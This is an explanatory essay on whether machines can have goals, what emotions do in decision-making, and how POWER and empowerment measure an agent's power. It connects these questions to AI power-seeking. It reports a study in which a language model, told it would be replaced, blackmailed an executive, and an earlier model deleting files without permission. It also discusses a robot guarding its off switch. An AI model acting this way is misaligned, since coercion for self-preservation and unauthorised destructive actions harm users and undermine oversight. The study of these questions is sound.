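A chess program's moves lead to new positions and eventually to a win, a loss or a draw. Suppose we change how knights move. A program that searches through possible continuations using a stored table of the rules will start putting its knights on different squares as soon as we give it the new table, so it passes the test for having goals. A program that turns each position straight into a move, and no longer learns, will keep playing as before. You might object that changing the table is rebuilding the program rather than informing it. The difference is clear with a person, because we can just tell them the new rule, but with a program it is hard to tell the two apart.

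The searching program also passes the test only within chess. If somebody wired the board so that moving the queen cut off the electricity, the program would still move the queen. The same limit keeps an ordinary chess program from guarding its off switch.

A language-model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that it can use tools, such as a web browser, and read the results. Suppose a user asks one to buy the cheapest train ticket to Leeds, but we have changed the site so that the "confirm" button empties the basket instead of completing the purchase. A competent agent presses the button, reads that the basket is empty, adds the ticket again and tries another button. The model's internal numbers were fixed in training and haven't changed, but its input now includes the record of the failed attempt. Kenton and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a trained policy, once frozen,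 is in general not an agent because it can't adapt. This one adapts within a single task, so it meets that requirement, at least on this occasion.

A strict reader could reply that the agent's rule for choosing never changed, since it always included "if one button fails, try another". But the same may be true of a person with sensible habits. We could also tell the agent that the user has cancelled the trip. If it stops trying to buy the ticket, the ticket was a means for the agent as well.

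*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the result of Kenton and colleagues' test can depend on how a researcher draws the diagram of causes. The test finds an agent when the diagram includes extra variables for the rules that govern the system, but finds none when they are left out, although the two diagrams describe essentially the same thing. The paper proposes measuring goal-directedness by degree instead, based on how well assuming a goal predicts what a system does. That seems better for something like the ticket-buying agent, which might recover from one kind of failure and not from another.

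### Learning what is useful

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) thinks a frozen system can still be an agent, because for him agency depends on how the system came to act as it does. He compares two programs. AlexNet learned to sort images into 1,000 categories by guessing and then receiving the correct label, and its guess about one image had no effect on which image came next. DQN learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. It never received the correct move, and each move it made affected what it saw next.

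This difference lets DQN learn that something is useful as a means. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will eventually follow if it takes action a in state s. After each action it moves the estimate in the direction of an error,

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward it has just received, γ is the discount rate and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new state.

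A program might play a game in which it can pick up either a coin worth 2 points or a key worth nothing. The key opens a chest worth 10 points, and the game then ends. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects each error completely. The first time it opens the chest, the error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so its estimate for opening the chest becomes 10. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + (0.9 × 10) − 0 = 9, so its estimate for picking up the key becomes 9. Because the coin is worth only 2, the program picks up the key from then on, although picking up the key earns no points itself and nobody told the program that keys are useful.

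Butlin concludes that an agent is a system that has learned how to respond to its inputs through a process sensitive to this kind of instrumental value. He starts from Dretske's theory of agency, which he finds too generous because it would count AlexNet as an agent. Suppose engineers record everything DQN would do and train a second program to copy it, using the method that trained AlexNet. Oddly, only DQN is an agent on Butlin's account, even though the two programs behave identically. This distinction may help explain why each program does what it does, but it does little to help predict what the copy will do next.

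He also held in 2022 that language models which only predict the next word are not agents, because in training their words never affected what they read next. Companies now train many models with reinforcement learning on tasks that take many steps, so his conclusion no longer covers the systems most people call AI agents. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) argues that systems which search ahead using a model of their environment may even act for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency as the ability to model what would result from different actions. DQN would apparently not meet this definition, since it has learned that keys are valuable without modelling what they lead to.

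Dung scores a system's agency on five dimensions instead of drawing a single dividing line. They are goal-directedness, autonomy (starting and learning on its own), efficacy (affecting the world without a human in between), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons it can reflect on). He defines all five without reference to consciousness, partly because agency would otherwise be as hard to detect as consciousness is. He leaves open whether an unconscious system could in fact score highly on all five.

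| | Kenton and colleagues | Butlin | Dung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, unless you include its designers | No, it has learned nothing | Minimal goal-directedness at most |
| Chess program that searches ahead | Yes, within chess | Only if it learned to play from reward | Goal-directed, with little effect outside the game |
| Language-model agent with tools | Yes, where it adjusts to what it finds | Yes, if its training rewarded whole sequences of actions | Goal-directed, with some autonomy, efficacy and planning |

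The table applies their criteria to cases they don't all discuss, and others might fill in some cells differently. Dung thinks a system needs at least minimal goal-directedness to seek power, and that autonomy, efficacy and planning make power-seeking more dangerous. He isn't sure whether intentionality makes it more or less dangerous, since a machine that can reflect on its goals might be harder to control but might also reconsider them.

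### Machines that don't give a damn

All these tests measure what a system does or how it learned to do it, and many philosophers think this leaves out the most important thing. In 1980 John Searle imagined himself in a room, following an English rulebook for answering Chinese questions with Chinese symbols. People outside think he understands Chinese, but he understands none of it. He argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, and that its symbols have only the meaning people give them. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) he contrasted a thirsty person, who really wants water, with a "thirsty" lawn, which only behaves a little as if it did.

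The coffee robot seems especially vulnerable to this objection. Its reward function assigns the number one to a certain state, but that state represents coffee only because a programmer decided it would. Someone else could use the same calculations to sort parcels. If nothing in the machine determines whether its goal is about coffee or parcels, it's hard to see how the goal could belong to the machine. Adding cameras and arms would not have satisfied Searle, who thought they would only give the man in the room more symbols.

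John Haugeland complained in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". He was writing about language, and he thought that only someone who could be ashamed or proud could understand even a simple story about shame or pride. The same complaint applies to goals. Losing matters to a human chess player, but a program that loses has only reached a final position that its designers labelled as a loss. On this view, the program never tried to win, because trying requires caring about the result.

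Enactivists think that mind grows out of the activity of living. In *Mind in Life* (2007), Evan Thompson argues that sugar is food only in relation to an organism that lives on it. A bacterium must constantly rebuild itself or die, so some things are good for it and others bad, without anyone assigning them values. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, develops this into an argument against artificial agents. A cell makes its own proteins and membranes, and its first goal is to keep doing so, which "nobody told it to do". An algorithm's goals always come from outside, even when vague instructions and enormous datasets make this hard to see. Jaeger adds that a computer keeps software and hardware as separate as possible, while an organism unites them, and that algorithms operate in a small world where somebody has already defined every problem.

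This is a serious case, but Jaeger's part of it doesn't support the popular objection that a machine needs feelings to have goals. He says natural agency requires no cognition or intention, and his example is a bacterium swimming toward food. Unless bacteria feel something, which few people believe, his view implies that things without feelings commonly have goals. He says machines lack goals because they don't make themselves. Feeling pain wouldn't be enough for a factory-built machine to pass his test, but a machine that continually rebuilt itself might come closer to passing, even if it felt nothing.

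Jaeger also concedes that algorithms can have purposes, a degree of autonomy and models of the physical world, but he insists that the purposes belong to somebody else. People often pursue goals that others gave them, though. An estate agent may not care who lives in a house and still work hard to sell it because her employer told her to. Jaeger could reply that she can refuse and a machine can't, and that her reasons for obeying, such as paying the rent, are her own. Those differences help determine whose goal it is, but they matter much less for predicting what she'll do to sell the house. Instrumental convergence requires a system that selects means to an end, wherever that end comes from.

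Much the same is true of Searle and Haugeland. Even if the coffee robot's states mean nothing to it and it doesn't give a damn about coffee, Russell's calculation is unaffected, because the button still raises the chance of the outcome with the higher number. Haugeland's point would count against the prediction if not caring made a system incompetent, as it often does with people. Antonio Damasio thinks that people need feeling to choose well, but that is a claim about how brains work. We can find out whether not caring makes a machine bad at pursuing ends by watching what the machine does.

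### Firms and other group agents

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some firms, courts and states are agents in their own right. An agent, in their view, has internal states that represent how things are, others that specify how things should be, and the capacity to act on both. A firm has accounts that record its position, targets to meet and a budget to act with, and economists predict its behaviour by treating it as rational.

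List and Pettit also have a good answer to the sceptic who says a firm's aims are really those of its directors. Suppose three directors have to decide whether to build a factory, and they all agree to build it only if demand will be high and costs will be low.

| Director | Will demand be high? | Will costs be low? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
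| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on both conditions and on the factory itself, it accepts the conditions but rejects the factory that follows from them. A firm that has to explain itself to banks can't keep contradicting itself this way, so the board might vote only on the two conditions and let those votes decide. The firm then builds a factory that two of its three directors oppose. Its plan comes from what the directors think, but you can't find it by asking what most of them want. This weakens the assumption that an agent's goal must be something somebody inside it feels.

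The example of a firm doesn't completely defeat the assumption that goals require feelings. Searle could say that a firm's goals derive from its directors, just as the meaning of a computer's symbols derives from its users, and Jaeger could say that a firm consists of organisms. But a firm's aims can differ from what most of the people in it want, so anyone who accepts that firms have goals still has to explain why feelings somewhere in the system should be necessary.

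### What "as if" gives up

A sceptic who still refuses to use the word "goal" for a machine can say that it behaves *as if* it had one, and most of the prediction remains. A coffee robot that behaves as if it wanted coffee will also behave as if it wanted to stay on, because the calculation is the same under either description. A robot of the kind Russell described would look for another way to the coffee if its first way were blocked, whereas Searle's thirsty lawn won't find the tap if you move the sprinkler.

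Knowing only that a system has so far behaved as if it wanted to win games limits even how well you can predict it, because many different rules could have produced that behaviour, and they may produce different behaviour in a situation nobody has tried. For example, DQN's engineers could change the game and retrain DQN on the new score, but to retrain Butlin's copy of DQN they would need a new set of recorded answers. To find out which kind of system you have, you need to change its situation, as Kenton and colleagues do, or look at its training and internal workings.

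Blaming a system is harder to justify if we say only that it acts as if it has goals. We usually call a false statement a lie only if the speaker meant to deceive. If a sales program misleads customers and we say only that it acted as if it wanted their money, we can't accuse it of lying, and any blame has to go to the people who built or ran it. That may often be the right result, but it leaves nobody to blame if those people took reasonable care and couldn't have foreseen what the program would do. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada asks whether an agent built on reinforcement learning can be responsible, meaning that it would be appropriate to praise, blame or punish it. Having goals isn't enough to make it responsible, since cats have goals and we don't hold them responsible for what they do. List and Pettit think a firm can be responsible because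 it can judge its options and control what it does, which requires much more than pursuing a goal.

Saying that a machine acts "as if" it had goals can explain why it guards its off switch, but doesn't show that pressing the switch would harm it. Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* describes sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, as arguably sufficient for a being to matter morally, and perhaps necessary. Dung thinks that minimal goal-directedness isn't enough for a being to matter morally, though he notes that some philosophers would give moral weight to more demanding kinds of agency without consciousness, such as the ability to reflect on one's interests and endorse them.

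## What do emotions do for a decision-maker, and what is missing without them?

If good decisions require emotion, a machine without it would be too incompetent to gain much power, whatever its goal. The best-known evidence that they do comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who described patients who kept their intelligence after a brain injury but lost much of their emotion and managed their lives badly.

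"Emotion" can mean a conscious feeling, such as the experience of being afraid. It can also mean a functional emotion, an internal state that guides behaviour in some of the ways an emotion does, whether or not anyone feels it. Damasio's patients lost some of both at once, so we can't tell from their troubles alone which one a good decision requires.

### Elliot and the four decks

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio calls one of these patients Elliot. Surgeons had removed a brain tumour and the frontal tissue it had damaged. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, but at work he could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort a pile of documents. He lost his job and his savings, and his marriage broke up. He told Damasio all this calmly, and said that things that had once moved him no longer did. He could list plenty of sensible responses to an awkward social situation, but remarked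 that he still wouldn't know what to do.

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that the body helps sort options before a person reasons about them. If a choice turns out badly, the brain links the situation with the bodily state that followed, such as a tight stomach. When a similar choice comes up, the brain revives that state, which marks the option as one to avoid. *Unconscious knowledge* likens this to a gut feeling and adds that the signal usually bypasses the body through an "as-if body loop". Damasio thinks these links depend on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. On this account, Elliot could foresee consequences, but none mattered more to him than the others.

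In *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (1994), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested such patients with a card game now called the Iowa Gambling Task. The player gets $2,000 in play money and draws cards one at a time from four decks. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. The game stops after 100 cards, though the player doesn't know this.

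| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | Loses $250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | Loses $250 |
| C | $50 | Five, adding up to $250 | Wins $250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | Wins $250 |

The 44 healthy players tried all the decks, favoured A and B for a while because they paid more, and then moved to C and D. A patient known as E.V.R., whom most readers take to be Elliot, kept going back to A and B, and so did six patients with similar injuries. E.V.R. played the game four times over several months and never improved. Nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain played as well as the healthy group, although several had poor memories.

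Bechara and colleagues reversed the game to test whether the patients simply loved big wins or did not mind losses. With the penalty now immediate and the reward delayed, they report from then-unpublished data that the patients paid too much attention to the penalty. They conclude that these patients ignore the future, whether it is good or bad.

In 1997 Damasio's group ran the game again while measuring how much the players' skin sweated. Before healthy players could say what was wrong with the bad decks, they began to sweat slightly when about to choose from one, and they began to avoid them. The patients did not sweat before choosing from a bad deck. Some of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

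### Did the players feel it or know it?

The 1997 result depends on how well the experimenters measured what players knew. Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the game in 2004 with much more detailed questions, and found that players who chose well could nearly always report enough about the decks to justify their choices. If so, knowledge could explain the good play and might also have caused the sweating. The two sides answered each other in 2005, and Chiu, Huang and colleagues re-examined the figures in 2022 in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*.

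Unlike Maia and McClelland, Fernie and Tunney (2013) measured sweating in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, and they also questioned their players every ten cards. Most players had some useful knowledge by about the twentieth card. According to *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, Fernie and Tunney found no difference in sweating between good and bad decks at any stage, although people played well. That paper's own experiments, which used a game with changing payoffs, also failed to support Damasio, though the paper is cautious about calling him wrong. Sweat is an indirect measure, and a signal that bypasses the body might not show up on the skin.

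The order of the cards could also explain the patients' bad play. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* prints a layout in which deck B pays $100 on each of its first eight cards without a penalty, and the ninth card brings a $1,250 penalty. Players therefore learn to like B and then have to unlearn it. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, and their patients with ventromedial damage played normally. The patients may therefore have trouble changing a preference they have already formed.

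A simple program can win this game by drawing one card from each deck and then always picking the deck with the best average so far. It stops drawing from A after five cards, when the average has fallen to $10, and from B after nine, when the average is about −$39. If the decks continue as they began, it never returns to either and ends at least $1,850 ahead. It has no body, and it keeps only a total and a count for each deck. Bechara and colleagues noticed that their patients also avoided a deck after a heavy loss, but went back after a few more turns. The program doesn't go back, because the loss stays in its average.

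Real-life decisions are harder than the task with four decks of cards, and Elliot had the most trouble with decisions where nobody can keep a running average of the results. But the patients don't show that a decision-maker without emotions must fail. They still reacted to gains and losses, so they had some emotion, and their brains had evolved to use emotion in making choices. Damage to a system that relies on emotion is little evidence of how a system designed without it would perform. The patients' calm also sometimes helped them. Damasio describes one who drove safely over ice because he didn't panic when his car began to slide. The next day, the same patient spent almost half an hour trying to choose between two dates for an appointment.

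### The jobs that emotions do

The psychologist Ulric Neisser objected in 1963 that computer programs didn't think as people do, partly because they had no emotions and served only one motive at a time. Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, accepted that this was true of existing programs and set out what they would need in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). He started from the fact that people have many needs and face sudden dangers, but can attend to only a few things at once.

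Someone with many needs has to be able to stop pursuing one of them. Simon lists four ways for this to happen: they reach the goal, get a result that is good enough, run out of time, or try everything they know and fail. He calls the last two "impatience" and "discouragement", but a chess program can have all four as ordinary rules. Needs that aren't urgent can wait in a queue.

A queue doesn't help when a car is coming at you. Simon says you also need a process that watches for urgent events while you do something else, and that can set your present task aside. The event may be a loud noise, a bodily need such as thirst, or a frightening memory. He identifies emotion largely with this interrupt mechanism. He suggests that the conscious feeling comes afterwards from the body's arousal, and he leaves it out of the theory. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) develop this idea by connecting emotions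 with interruptions and conflicts among a person's goals.

Simon's theory also explains why practice makes people calmer. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while an experienced cyclist can do both with few interruptions. The theory probably doesn't cover every emotion, as Simon admits. Being moved by music, for instance, doesn't usually interrupt anything.

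| Job | How an emotion does it in people | Machine counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Marking options as good or bad | Unease on reaching for a costly deck | A learned estimate of future reward |
| Setting priorities | Hunger that overtakes interest in a book | Weights on goals, or a queue |
| Interrupting | Fright at a sudden noise | A process that watches for urgent events |
| Learning | Disappointment after a loss | The error between expected and actual reward |
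| Stopping | Satisfaction, boredom, discouragement | A target, a time limit, a limit on failed attempts |
| Preparing the body to act | A racing heart | None in a program without a body |
| Colouring everything for hours | Staying sad after bad news | No clear counterpart in language models |

The first five jobs matter most for pursuing a goal, and engineers have built counterparts to all five without trying to produce feelings. A program that learns to pick up a key because it opens a chest has something like a marker on the key. Feelings may still help with some of these jobs, or a machine good enough at all of them might turn out to feel something.

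### Giving a machine something to lose

Damasio has since argued that machines would choose better if they had to look after themselves. Living things stay alive by keeping their temperature, energy and chemistry within narrow limits, which is called homeostasis, and he thinks feelings tell an animal how well this is going. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Damasio propose building robots from soft, easily damaged materials full of sensors. The robots would have to keep their own condition within a safe range, and because their survival would be at risk, they would have a reason of their own to prefer some outcomes to others. The paper doesn't test whether such robots would choose better.

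Building a robot as Man and Damasio suggest would also change the argument about power, because staying intact would be one of the robot's final goals. Unlike Russell's coffee robot, it would protect itself even when it had no task. Its designers would have deliberately given it the survival instinct that Zador and LeCun said machines lack.

LeCun himself has proposed building drives into machines. His design, in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), has an "intrinsic cost" that measures the machine's discomfort from moment to moment, by a rule the machine can't change. A second part, the critic, learns to predict that cost, and the machine plans actions that it expects to keep the cost low. LeCun writes that such a machine would have the equivalent of emotions, produced either by its current intrinsic cost or by the critic's prediction of future cost. The critic does much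 the same job as Damasio's somatic markers, but the design leaves open whether the machine would feel the discomfort.

The machine's behavior then depends on what engineers put into the cost. LeCun suggests making the cost low when the machine sees that people nearby are happy, which would work a little like sympathy. He also suggests making it low when the machine influences the world around it, so that it learns to act. That second drive would be a mild form of intrinsic power-seeking, the pursuit of power for its own sake. It might be harmless in a small robot learning to push blocks, but it's an odd proposal from LeCun, who has argued that machines won't want power unless somebody builds that desire into them.

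### "Desperate" and "calm" inside a language model

A language model can learn to represent emotions without anyone designing it to. It is trained to predict human writing, and representing anger makes it easier to predict what an angry customer will say next. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write short stories about characters with each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, and for each emotion they subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result is a "vector", a pattern of activity that represents that emotion.

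They could then steer the model by adding a vector to its activity, or subtracting it, while the model worked. In one test, the model plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, an early version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting the same amount reduced it to zero. Adding "calm" also reduced the rate to zero, while subtracting it raised the rate to 66%. So changing these representations changed coercive behaviour, at least in this scenario.

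Reducing an emotion did not always make the model safer. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model then seemed confident and showed few moral doubts about it. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions doesn't explain the results. Adding a little "angry" increased blackmail, but with a lot more, the model exposed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage.

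The effect of calm also seems to vary with the task. Anthropic studied an earlier version of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, when it was about to take a destructive action the user hadn't allowed, such as deleting files. Adding "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and do more damage, whereas adding frustration or paranoia made it stop and think. Calm may remove both the pressure that leads to blackmail and the worry that makes a model check before deleting something.

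These representations causally influence behaviour, but it's less clear that they should be called "functional emotions". Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, object that an emotion reorganises the whole system for a time. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to run, whereas they think the vectors only shift what the model writes. Their objection doesn't depend on the model's lack of a body or possible lack of feeling. The vectors do seem to track the emotion relevant to the next few words, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state belonging to the assistant. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) accepts that language models have a limited emotional organisation but denies that this gives them an emotional character.

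Goldenberg and Gross may overstate it when they say that nothing like a faster decision takes place. In the Mythos experiments, "relaxed" changed how long the model deliberated before acting, and more deliberation made destructive actions less likely. That is a change in processing, though a much narrower one than fear produces in a person.

None of this shows that a model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues say their work doesn't address that question. The model uses the same vectors for itself, for the user and for characters in stories, so an active "desperate" vector may mean only that desperation is relevant to the text. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, asks whether models even have functional valence, meaning states that play the same role as pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and finds that the evidence doesn't distinguish it from preferences, value judgements or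 role-play. One experiment he discusses gave models transcripts of conversations, presented as their own, and asked which had made them happier. A model could answer by working out how the assistant in the transcript would feel, just as you can say which scene in a film was worse for the hero.

### What ambitious people want

Some people seek power for its own sake. The psychologist David McClelland measured a "need for power" by asking people to write stories about ambiguous pictures and counting how often the characters tried to have an impact on others. People who score high find influence rewarding in itself. In *Power Is the Great Motivator* (1976), he and David Burnham reported that good managers tended to need power more than they needed to be liked, but also to show self-control and to use their power for the organisation. Story tests are imprecise, since the same person can score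 quite differently on another day. Still, the research supports a distinction that the argument about machines needs, because it treats enjoyment of influence as something that varies between people and is separate from their other reasons for wanting power.

The evidence on testosterone is weaker than Pinker suggests when he blames it for despots, or than Zador and LeCun suggest when they link it to dominance. Geniole and colleagues combined the human studies in 2020 and found a correlation of only about 0.05 between people's usual testosterone level and their aggression. In a 2010 experiment by Christoph Eisenegger and colleagues, women given testosterone made fairer offers in a bargaining game than women given a placebo, while women who *believed* they had received testosterone made less fair offers. Jean-Claude Dreher and colleagues gave it to young men in 2016 and found that they punished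 unfair offers more harshly but also rewarded generous ones more. One reading is that testosterone makes people care about status and do whatever earns it in their situation, which may be generosity. People would then seek dominance partly as a means to status.

### Without the relish, and without the guilt

A machine without feelings can't enjoy being in charge, feel humiliated by a rival, want revenge, or dread being unimportant. These feelings lead people to seek far more power than their other goals require, and to keep it after it stops being useful. A machine that seeks power only as a means has no reason to keep seeking it once it stops helping, and pride wouldn't prevent the machine from giving up power if doing so served its goals better.

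This is a good argument that unfeeling machines would be less ambitious than the worst people. It doesn't show that they would seek little power, because for some goals more power is always useful. Hobbes's reason for seeking more power, to secure what you already have, applies even to an agent that doesn't enjoy power.

Feelings also hold people back. Guilt can stop someone from cheating even when nobody would find out. Sympathy makes it unpleasant to hurt people who are in the way. Ambitious people get tired, frightened and bored, and some eventually feel that they have enough. If a machine feels none of this, and nobody has given it a substitute, its only reason to avoid harming someone is the risk to its own goal.

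Some cases of brain damage suggest that a lack of restraint and a lack of competence go together. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage* (Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, 1999) describes two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Their basic cognitive abilities were normal, but their social behaviour was severely impaired and they were insensitive to future consequences. A person who ignores the future would probably struggle to build up power, however little guilt he felt.

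An engineer can build a machine that considers long-term consequences but is indifferent to people by setting its discount factor close to 1 and leaving other people out of its reward function. The engineer can also build in restraints that work without being felt. A stopping rule can do the job of satiety, and a penalty for harming people can do some of the job of guilt, provided it covers the harms that matter and the machine can't find a way around it.

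Language models may have learned restraints as well as drives from human writing, because people write about doubt and remorse as well as ambition. When Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted a model's representation of "nervous", it became less hesitant about blackmail. Anyone trying to make a model less emotional therefore needs to know whether the emotion they are removing was pushing it toward harm or restraining it.

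## How can power be measured without mentioning feelings?

A machine without emotions can still be well or badly placed to get things done. Turner and colleagues measure this with POWER, which averages how well placed an agent is across many possible goals. An older measure, empowerment, leaves goals out and measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. Neither formula has a term for feelings, but users must choose the inputs, and that choice can change which state ranks as most powerful.

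### From one goal to many

Imagine a cleaning robot that can be in the kitchen or the study and can stay in either for as long as it likes. Its reward function gives the kitchen 0.4 and the study 0.9. If it starts in the kitchen, its best plan is to go to the study and stay there. With a discount rate of γ = 0.9, the reward at the start counts in full, the next one counts 0.9 times, the one after that 0.81 times, and so on. The total is

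0.4 + (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.81 × 0.9) + … = 8.5.

This is the kitchen's optimal value for that reward function, written V*(s, γ). It is the highest discounted reward that any policy can obtain from state s, so it measures how well the robot can achieve one goal from there. Turner and colleagues want to know how well the robot can achieve a range of goals, so they average the optimal value over many reward functions. Somebody has to choose the probability distribution that weights these functions.

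The average has two faults as a measure of power. It includes the reward for the state the robot is already in, which it can do nothing about. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99 the robot's plan is worth 89.5 instead of 8.5, although the robot does exactly the same thing. Turner and colleagues therefore subtract the reward for the present state and rescale what is left:

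POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here s is the state whose power we are measuring, R(s) is the reward for being in it, and E means the average over the chosen distribution of reward functions. After we subtract R(s), the remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³, …, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by the fraction at the front, (1 − γ)/γ, makes the weights add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average of future rewards instead of a sum. For the robot's one reward function, γ = 0.9 gives 8.1 × (0.1/0.9) = 0.9, and γ = 0.99 gives 89.1 × (0.01/0.99) = 0.9. Both results equal the reward for the study, where the robot will spend its whole future.

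### Three states and their scores

Turner and colleagues calculate POWER for three states in a small abstract environment. They draw each state's reward independently, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely. We can think of these states as situations the cleaning robot might be in.

A robot that has been shut down for good has only one possible future, in which it receives the reward for the "off" state. That reward is 1/2 on average, so shutdown has a POWER of 1/2 at every discount rate.

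A robot in the kitchen that is free to use the study can stay in whichever room has the higher reward, so its POWER is the expected value of the better of two draws. For any x from 0 to 1, one draw falls below x with probability x, and both do with probability x². The better draw therefore exceeds x with probability 1 − x², and adding this up over all x from 0 to 1 gives 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Similarly, two random cuts divide a ruler into three pieces with the same average length, so the higher cut is on average two-thirds of the way along.

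Now replace the study with a balcony where the robot can't stay. If it goes out, it has to come back to the kitchen on the next step. When the balcony has the higher reward, the best plan is to go back and forth. On steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, the robot therefore gets the better of the two rewards, which averages 2/3. On steps 2, 4, 6 and so on, it gets the kitchen's reward, which averages 1/2. Each even step counts γ times as much as the odd step before it, so the kitchen's POWER is

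(1/(1 + γ)) × (2/3 + γ/2).

At γ = 0.5 this is about 0.61. It falls towards 7/12, or about 0.58, as γ approaches 1, because a higher γ gives more weight to the steps on which the robot has no choice.

Each additional room the robot can freely reach raises the score by less than the one before. The best of n draws averages n/(n + 1), so three rooms give 3/4 and nine give 9/10 if the robot can reach each of them in one step and stay. Turner and colleagues also prove that no state can score more than the average reward of the best state in the whole environment. A state reaches this limit if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and stay there.

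### How the distribution of goals changes the answer

Shutdown scores 1/2 even though a robot that is off can't do anything, so a POWER score means little until you compare it with another. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, a 2026 paper that compares measures of power, objects that POWER mixes control with luck, because a state that brings plenty of reward whatever the agent does will score high. If we draw the reward for shutdown from between 0.8 and 1 and leave the other rewards as they were, shutdown scores 0.9, which is more than the kitchen with free use of the study.

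Turner and colleagues give a more extreme case. If the distribution contains only one reward function, which gives 1 for shutdown and 0 for everything else, shutdown has a POWER of 1, the highest score. The kitchen scores 0 if the robot has no way to switch itself off. A state from which it could switch itself off in one step would also score 1, because POWER ignores the present reward and every later reward would be 1.

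A less extreme distribution can also reverse the order. Suppose the robot's goal rewards only shutdown with probability q, and otherwise we draw all the rewards evenly as before. Shutdown then scores q + (1 − q)/2, while the kitchen with the study scores (1 − q) × 2/3. The scores are equal when q is 1/7, and shutdown has more POWER when q is higher. So the claim that a shut-down machine has little power depends on which goals we assume it might have and how likely we assume each one is.

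The kitchen's POWER of 2/3 also depends on the assumption that rewards are independent. Someone who wants a quiet place to sit may value the kitchen and the study for the same reason. If the two rooms always have the same reward, the choice between them adds nothing, and the kitchen's POWER falls to 1/2.

Turner and colleagues prove theorems about what happens when you reassign the same rewards to different states in every possible way, instead of claiming that one distribution is correct. The definitions Tarsney uses need no distribution of goals, but they leave many pairs of positions unranked.

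### Empowerment

*Empowerment* (2005), by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, proposed a measure that doesn't need a reward function designed for each case. Their *Keep Your Options Open* (2008) describes it as measuring the options "available and visible to the organism". A 2013 survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani, also called *Empowerment*, explains the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because it leaves them better prepared.

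Empowerment treats an agent's actions as a way of sending a message to its own later sensors. The size of the longest message it could reliably send, in bits, is the capacity of the channel from its actions to what it observes. In symbols,

empowerment = max [H(S) − H(S | A)],

where A is the action, or a sequence of n actions, and S is what the sensors register afterwards. H(S) is how uncertain you would be about the sensor reading if you didn't know the action, and H(S | A) is how uncertain you would still be if you did. The difference tells you how much the action determines the reading. "Max" means that we use whatever way of choosing actions makes this difference largest, since the measure concerns what the agent *could* do.

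If each action has only one possible result, H(S | A) is zero, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach and tell apart. For example, an agent on a grid might be able to move one square north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. In the middle of an open floor, it can reach five squares in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. In a corner it can reach three squares, which gives about 1.58 bits. With walls on all four sides, it can only stay where it is, so its empowerment is zero bits.

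Salge and colleagues report that empowerment in a 10-by-10 maze ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits when the agent plans five steps ahead, so it can reach about 11 squares from the worst position and about 46 from the best. If it plans 100 steps ahead, it can reach all 100 squares from anywhere, so every position has the same empowerment and the measure can't be used to rank them. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

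Chance reduces empowerment. The mouse that heads left or right on ice and slips to the opposite side a quarter of the time has only about 0.19 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit without the ice. If it slipped half the time, its choice would make no difference to where it ended up, and its empowerment would be zero.

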